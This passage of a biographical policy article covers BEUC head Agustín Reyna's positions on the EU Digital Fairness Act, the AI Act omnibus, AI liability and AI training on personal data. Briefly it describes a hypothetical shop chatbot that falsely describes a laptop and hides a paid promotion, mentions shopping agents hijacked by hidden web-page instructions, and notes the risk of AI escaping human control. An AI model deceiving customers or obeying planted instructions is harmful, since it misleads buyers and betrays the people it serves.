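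The proposal also takes up an idea from Reyna's 2017 article with Helberger and Zuiderveen Borgesius, that circumstances can make an ordinary consumer vulnerable. The UCPD refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The new text adds any "misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a person's judgment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome this change in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). Yet the specific ban on personalised advertising covers only minors and sensitive data, such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising does not include one, as noted on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Anyone trying to stop a company from timing its adverts to a customer's low moments would probably have to rely on the general rules.

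The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, objected on the day of publication. CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) argues that the DSA and data protection law already deal with dark patterns, addictive design and personalised advertising, and that authorities should enforce those laws first. This is only partly right about dark patterns, because the DSA's ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD covers. An airline selling tickets on its own site, for example, falls outside the ban. The objection about overlap is stronger for addictive design, which the Commission's proposed EU KIDS Act also covers.

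CCIA also finds the new idea of vulnerability vague. A company expected to foresee that a customer is addicted or in financial distress might have to monitor customers more closely, which would conflict with data protection law. The articles on advertising and pricing partly address this objection because they do not require traders to process extra data to identify vulnerable customers. But they do not settle what a company should foresee under the general rules. CCIA adds that a ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on two-step login. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, and an exception for security messages would fix the problem.

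Digital rights campaigners also criticised the proposal. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) credits the Commission with years of serious work but thinks the proposal leaves too much to users. For example, the people who most need the off switch for addictive features may be the least likely to use it. Reyna's phrase about giving consumers "back control" leaves unclear whether BEUC would accept a switch or insist that such features be off by default.

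The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, which leaves companies little time to redesign their websites.

### The food safety board

On 29 June 2026 the member states appointed Reyna to the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that gives scientific advice on food risks. His earlier outside posts had been in competition and finance. The board sets the agency's budget and annual work plans, appoints its Executive Director and leading scientific experts, and oversees its finances. It does not write the scientific opinions, so Reyna has no direct say in whether EFSA considers an additive or a pesticide safe. BEUC (2026) said it wanted to help safeguard the agency's independence and scientific rigour. Reyna called it an honour to represent consumers on the board and said Europe's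 food safety standards must stay high.

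## Positions on artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2026

The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, two days before Reyna took office. Pachl had led BEUC's work on it. Most of Reyna's statements on AI as Director-General are about what the Act leaves out or what the EU has since removed from it.

The Act sets duties according to the risk of a use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, or rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated matters. High-risk systems are legal but face the strictest duties. Some make or support sensitive decisions, such as sorting CVs, scoring loan applicants or pricing life insurance. Others are part of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and some toys. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Chatbots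 and image generators have lighter transparency duties, and spam filters have almost no duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT.

### Everyday products

Reyna told Armangau and Kroet in August 2024 that the "key focus" was protection for "everyday consumer products powered by AI", many of which he said fell outside the Act's scope. This slightly overstates the gap, since the Act's transparency duties cover many of these products, though its strict duties don't. He said consumer law also applies to them, although legislators had not designed it with AI in mind. He said the EU still had to work out how to regulate ChatGPT and AI-driven consumer assistance, for example, and he wanted rules for "what happens when things go wrong".

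Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot for a laptop under €800 that can edit video. The chatbot recommends one and falsely says it has a separate graphics card. It does not mention that the manufacturer pays the shop to promote this model.

Recommending laptops is not a high-risk use, so the AI Act does not require anyone to test the advice for accuracy. The provider must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text as artificial in a form that software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists chatbot responses among the content that businesses should check for this marking. The shop must support its staff in learning about AI. None of these duties improves the advice. Using AI to score a customer's credit before offering instalments is high-risk, and the strict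 duties will apply to a shop's use of it from December 2027.

Consumer law also covers the advice itself. The claim about the graphics card breaches the UCPD if it is likely to change the average buyer's decision, and the shop cannot blame the software, because the directive does not require intent. Hiding the manufacturer's payment may be a misleading omission. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* adds that the directive's ban on manipulated reviews and ratings is also relevant to AI-driven search results. The buyer can normally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery. After that, they can still demand a remedy because the laptop does not match the seller's description.

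The law is much less clear when the advice is manipulative but not false. The chatbot might detect that the customer is worried about a deadline and steer them towards a more expensive model. A court would then have to decide how an average consumer would have reacted to a conversation that only one person had, and that person may not have kept a copy. If the recommendation came from ChatGPT and nobody had paid for it, it might not count as a commercial practice. Reyna's criticism of consumer law is therefore convincing for personalised persuasion, but less so for misinformation, which the existing rules handle well.

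### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), it was meant to strengthen the procedural position of people who sue over harm outside a contract. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. This would have helped, for example, a rejected job applicant who suspects bias but cannot examine the software.

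Reyna said in 2024 that BEUC was following the proposed AI liability directive closely and waiting to see what the new Parliament would do with it. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised EU regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog notes that the proposal was already in trouble. The Parliament's consumer protection committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament paper *AI liability directive*.

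BEUC had gone to the same summit to argue that AI was an "exciting opportunity" for consumers but needed guardrails and healthy competition. A week later, Reyna argued in a post listed in *All posts by Agustin Reyna* that consumer protection would help people take up AI. He responded to the withdrawal in BEUC's *EU Commission work plan scraps key consumer-relevant files* (2025), saying that people using AI must be sure "someone will be held accountable when something goes wrong". He asked how the Commission would now ensure this and told it not to listen only to industry.

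CCIA, the technology industry group, called the withdrawal "a positive and welcome development", Coulter reported for the news site Sifted. Coulter also quoted a critic who feared that 27 different national systems would suffocate European start-ups. BEUC and five other organisations, including Mozilla, made a similar point about fragmentation in an April 2025 letter, which the digital rights group CDT published as *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025). The six organisations accepted that the proposal had needed improvement and asked the Commission to start work on new rules immediately. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

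The EU did adopt a sister proposal, the new Product Liability Directive, in October 2024, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for an unfair rejection by a bank or employer. The laptop buyer needs neither directive, because they have a contract with the shop. The withdrawal left a smaller gap than Reyna's comment suggests, but a serious one for people whom an AI system has wrongly turned down.

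### The AI omnibus

The next dispute was about the AI Act itself. After press reports that the Commission planned to reopen the Act and the EU's data protection law, Reyna wrote to two commissioners on 12 November 2025. In the letter, BEUC (2025) objected to a possible "stop the clock" on the Act and to lighter rules for mid-sized companies. He also complained that the Commission had prepared no impact assessment.

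The Commission published its proposals on 19 November. The part on the AI Act became known as the AI omnibus, and the part on personal data as the digital omnibus. Reyna said the package could "only be read as deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", according to BEUC's *EU's plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies* (2025). He wanted legislators to make compliance easier without reducing consumers' rights. BEUC welcomed the Commission's plan for a "Digital Fitness Check", a wider review of EU digital law.

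Under the Commission's plan, the high-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready. Without that confirmation, they would have started in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products.

BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a position paper from February, made six demands. On timing, BEUC wanted the Commission to reconsider the delay, or at least to make any extension unconditional, short and non-renewable. BEUC also wanted to:

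- keep the public register of systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk rules on their own judgment;
- limit the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to check AI systems for bias;
- reserve the lighter rules for genuinely small companies;
- keep companies responsible for teaching their staff about AI;
- give national authorities direct access to information from AI companies.

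The demand about the register is the most persuasive. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk already has to write down why, so registering the decision adds little work. Without the register, outsiders could not see how often companies exempted themselves. BEUC also supported giving the Commission's AI Office more powers, if it had enough staff, and warned that "one bottleneck should not replace another".

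The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March. It kept the register, which BEUC welcomed, and added a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, which BEUC welcomed "cautiously". But the Parliament also wanted to move many AI products out of the Act's direct scope and leave them to each sector's safety laws. In BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026), Reyna said the ban addressed "serious harms", but that children's toys, smartwatches and medical devices could lose the highest level of protection.

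In April, BEUC explained its caution about the ban in *AI Omnibus*, a paper for the final negotiations. BEUC feared that loose wording could make open-source general-purpose models illegal. It also asked that national authorities be able to act against very large platforms when the Commission had not.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Medical devices and toys stayed in the Act, which BEUC called good news, but machinery did not. BEUC also welcomed the decisions to keep the register, though with fewer details, and to set an earlier deadline for marking AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed. Reyna was much less positive, criticising a "rushed process" and a "more complex, less effective" law in BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026). He also said the EU had adopted the protections barely a year earlier,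 but almost two years had passed.

The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Subject | What the EU adopted | BEUC's view |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties start on 2 December 2027, not 2 August 2026 | Opposed |
| High-risk AI in products | Duties start on 2 August 2028, not 2 August 2027 | Opposed |
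| Machinery | Sector rules instead of the Act's high-risk duties | Opposed |
| Future changes | The Commission can limit some duties for certain products by delegated act | Opposed |
| Marking AI-generated content | Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 | Opposed the delay, welcomed the shorter deadline |
| Intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Ban on AI systems that generate them, from 2 December 2026 | Welcomed |
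| AI literacy | Companies must support staff learning, but no longer ensure a sufficient level | Wanted to keep the original duty |
| Small mid-caps (up to 750 staff) | Some of the relief for small companies | Opposed |

On the day of adoption, BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) called the ban on intimate images "welcome, albeit long overdue". People had used Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, to generate thousands of sexualised images of women and children. BEUC also warned that consumers might have to wait "several more years" for protections due in August 2026. The delay is in fact 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products, where the original deadline was August 2027, as datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* shows.

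### Was this deregulation for Big Tech?

The Commission mainly argued that member states had been slow to set up their part of the system and that companies needed time to adapt. CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but wanted "bolder" changes. Among other things, it asked for a higher computing threshold for deciding which AI models pose a "systemic risk", according to Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. The Commission had not proposed raising the threshold.

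There is good evidence of the practical problem. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents companies that test and certify products, told Armangau that many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Without those authorities, they could not approve the bodies that check high-risk systems. BEUC had cited the TIC Council as an industry opponent of the delay, so Taidi had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

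BEUC replied that the companies asking for more time were mainly responsible for the late standards. If so, the delay rewards them. But enforcing the duties in August 2026 would still have been hard without standards or inspectors. BEUC had a better fallback demand, which was to keep the original date for people's right to an explanation of AI-based decisions. A bank does not need a European technical standard to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. In the meantime, data protection and consumer credit law already give borrowers some rights over automated decisions.

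The adopted text does not support Reyna's phrase "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", at least for the AI Act. Banks, insurers and makers of recruitment software also benefit from the later dates, and the lighter rules for mid-caps exclude the largest companies. BEUC also got part of what it wanted on timing. The final law has what the Council of the EU's *Timeline* calls a "fixed timeline", and the start no longer depends on a Commission decision, though the EU could still pass another delay.

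BEUC's warning about delegated acts needs a similar qualification. These are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers a law gives it, and the Parliament or the Council can block them. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) states in its recitals that the Commission may limit a duty only where product safety law provides equivalent protection, and must not lower the Act's level of protection. BEUC left this condition out of its statement on the May deal. The risk is that the Commission itself judges what counts as equivalent, and companies will lobby it to be generous.

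A less noticed change to what counts as a "safety component" may matter more for household products. Whether AI in a product is high-risk can depend on whether it is such a component. The recitals now exclude systems that only provide user assistance, convenience or better performance, and the provider's intended purpose is relevant. A maker could therefore present an AI feature in a toy as a convenience and argue that it has no safety function. BEUC had asked legislators in April to reject any change to how the Act classifies high-risk systems.

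BEUC exaggerated when it described the deal as allowing "uncontrolled processing" of sensitive data. The law now also lets companies use such data to check lower-risk systems for bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary, with the safeguards that already applied to high-risk systems. BEUC made a better argument in February, when it pointed out that companies themselves would assess whether they needed the data.

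The final wording of the image ban largely addresses BEUC's concern about open-source models. The ban covers systems intended to produce the prohibited material, and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce it because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Developing a model that is technically capable of producing such material remains legal.

### Training AI on personal data

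The charge about Big Tech fits the digital omnibus better. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to use personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest lets a company use data without asking the person, unless that person's rights outweigh the company's reasons. The Commission proposed to state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI systems.

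BEUC's *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) rejects the proposal to let companies train AI on people's personal data unless they object. BEUC argues that people cannot foresee how AI companies will use what they once posted or wrote. Someone who shared family photos on Facebook in 2012 was not thinking about image generators. BEUC expects few people to use the right to object, because companies' objection procedures are often long and confusing. An objection may also come too late, since it is difficult to remove one person's data from a model after training.

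BEUC also says there would be "no limit" on the amount or type of data, but this is an overstatement because a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights. European data protection authorities had already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest could justify AI training in some cases, and *Digital Omnibus*, by the EU advisory committee EESC, describes the proposal as a clarification. But a general rule in the GDPR would make it harder for an authority or court to insist on consent in a particular case.

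In his November 2025 letter, Reyna connected this to competition, writing that the change would strengthen AI developers and Big Tech in the US and China, and that consumers would pay twice, "with their data and money". Companies with a lot of user data would gain from the change, but a strict consent rule could help them too. Meta can ask hundreds of millions of users for permission with one pop-up, while a start-up that collects text from the open web has no practical way to ask anyone.

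BEUC opposed parts of the proposal but supported a single place to report data breaches and, with some caution, browser signals that would tell websites a user's cookie preferences. When the Parliament and the Council finished the AI omnibus in June 2026, they had not yet agreed on the digital omnibus. Reyna had urged them in May "to avoid making the same mistakes" with it.

### ChatGPT, shopping agents and catastrophic risk

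On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, which partly answered Reyna's 2024 question about how to regulate it. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors or to users' mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. Neither Reyna nor BEUC appears to have commented on the designation. The designation would not solve the laptop buyer's problem, because these duties cover risks across the whole service, not compensation for one bad recommendation.

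They do not appear to have taken a public position on AI agents that shop for consumers either. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that these agents are a problem for consumer law because EU rules assume that a person reads the information and makes the purchase. For example, a buyer has to acknowledge explicitly that an order means paying, and it is unclear whether an agent can do this for them. Someone could also trick the agent with hidden instructions on a web page, and the ban on dark patterns does not protect software. If the agent orders the wrong laptop, existing law gives little guidance on whether the customer, the shop or the agent's provider should bear the loss. This gap is similar to the one Reyna described in 2024. Busch thinks waiting is now riskier than acting early.

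Reyna does not appear to have taken a position on catastrophic AI risk, meaning the possibility that very capable systems cause mass harm or escape human control. Of the ten posts on his BEUC author page, only the one on the Paris summit is about AI, and none has a title about catastrophic risk. His comments on the omnibus concern consumer products, personal data and deepfakes, and do not mention the "systemic risk" threshold that CCIA wanted to raise.
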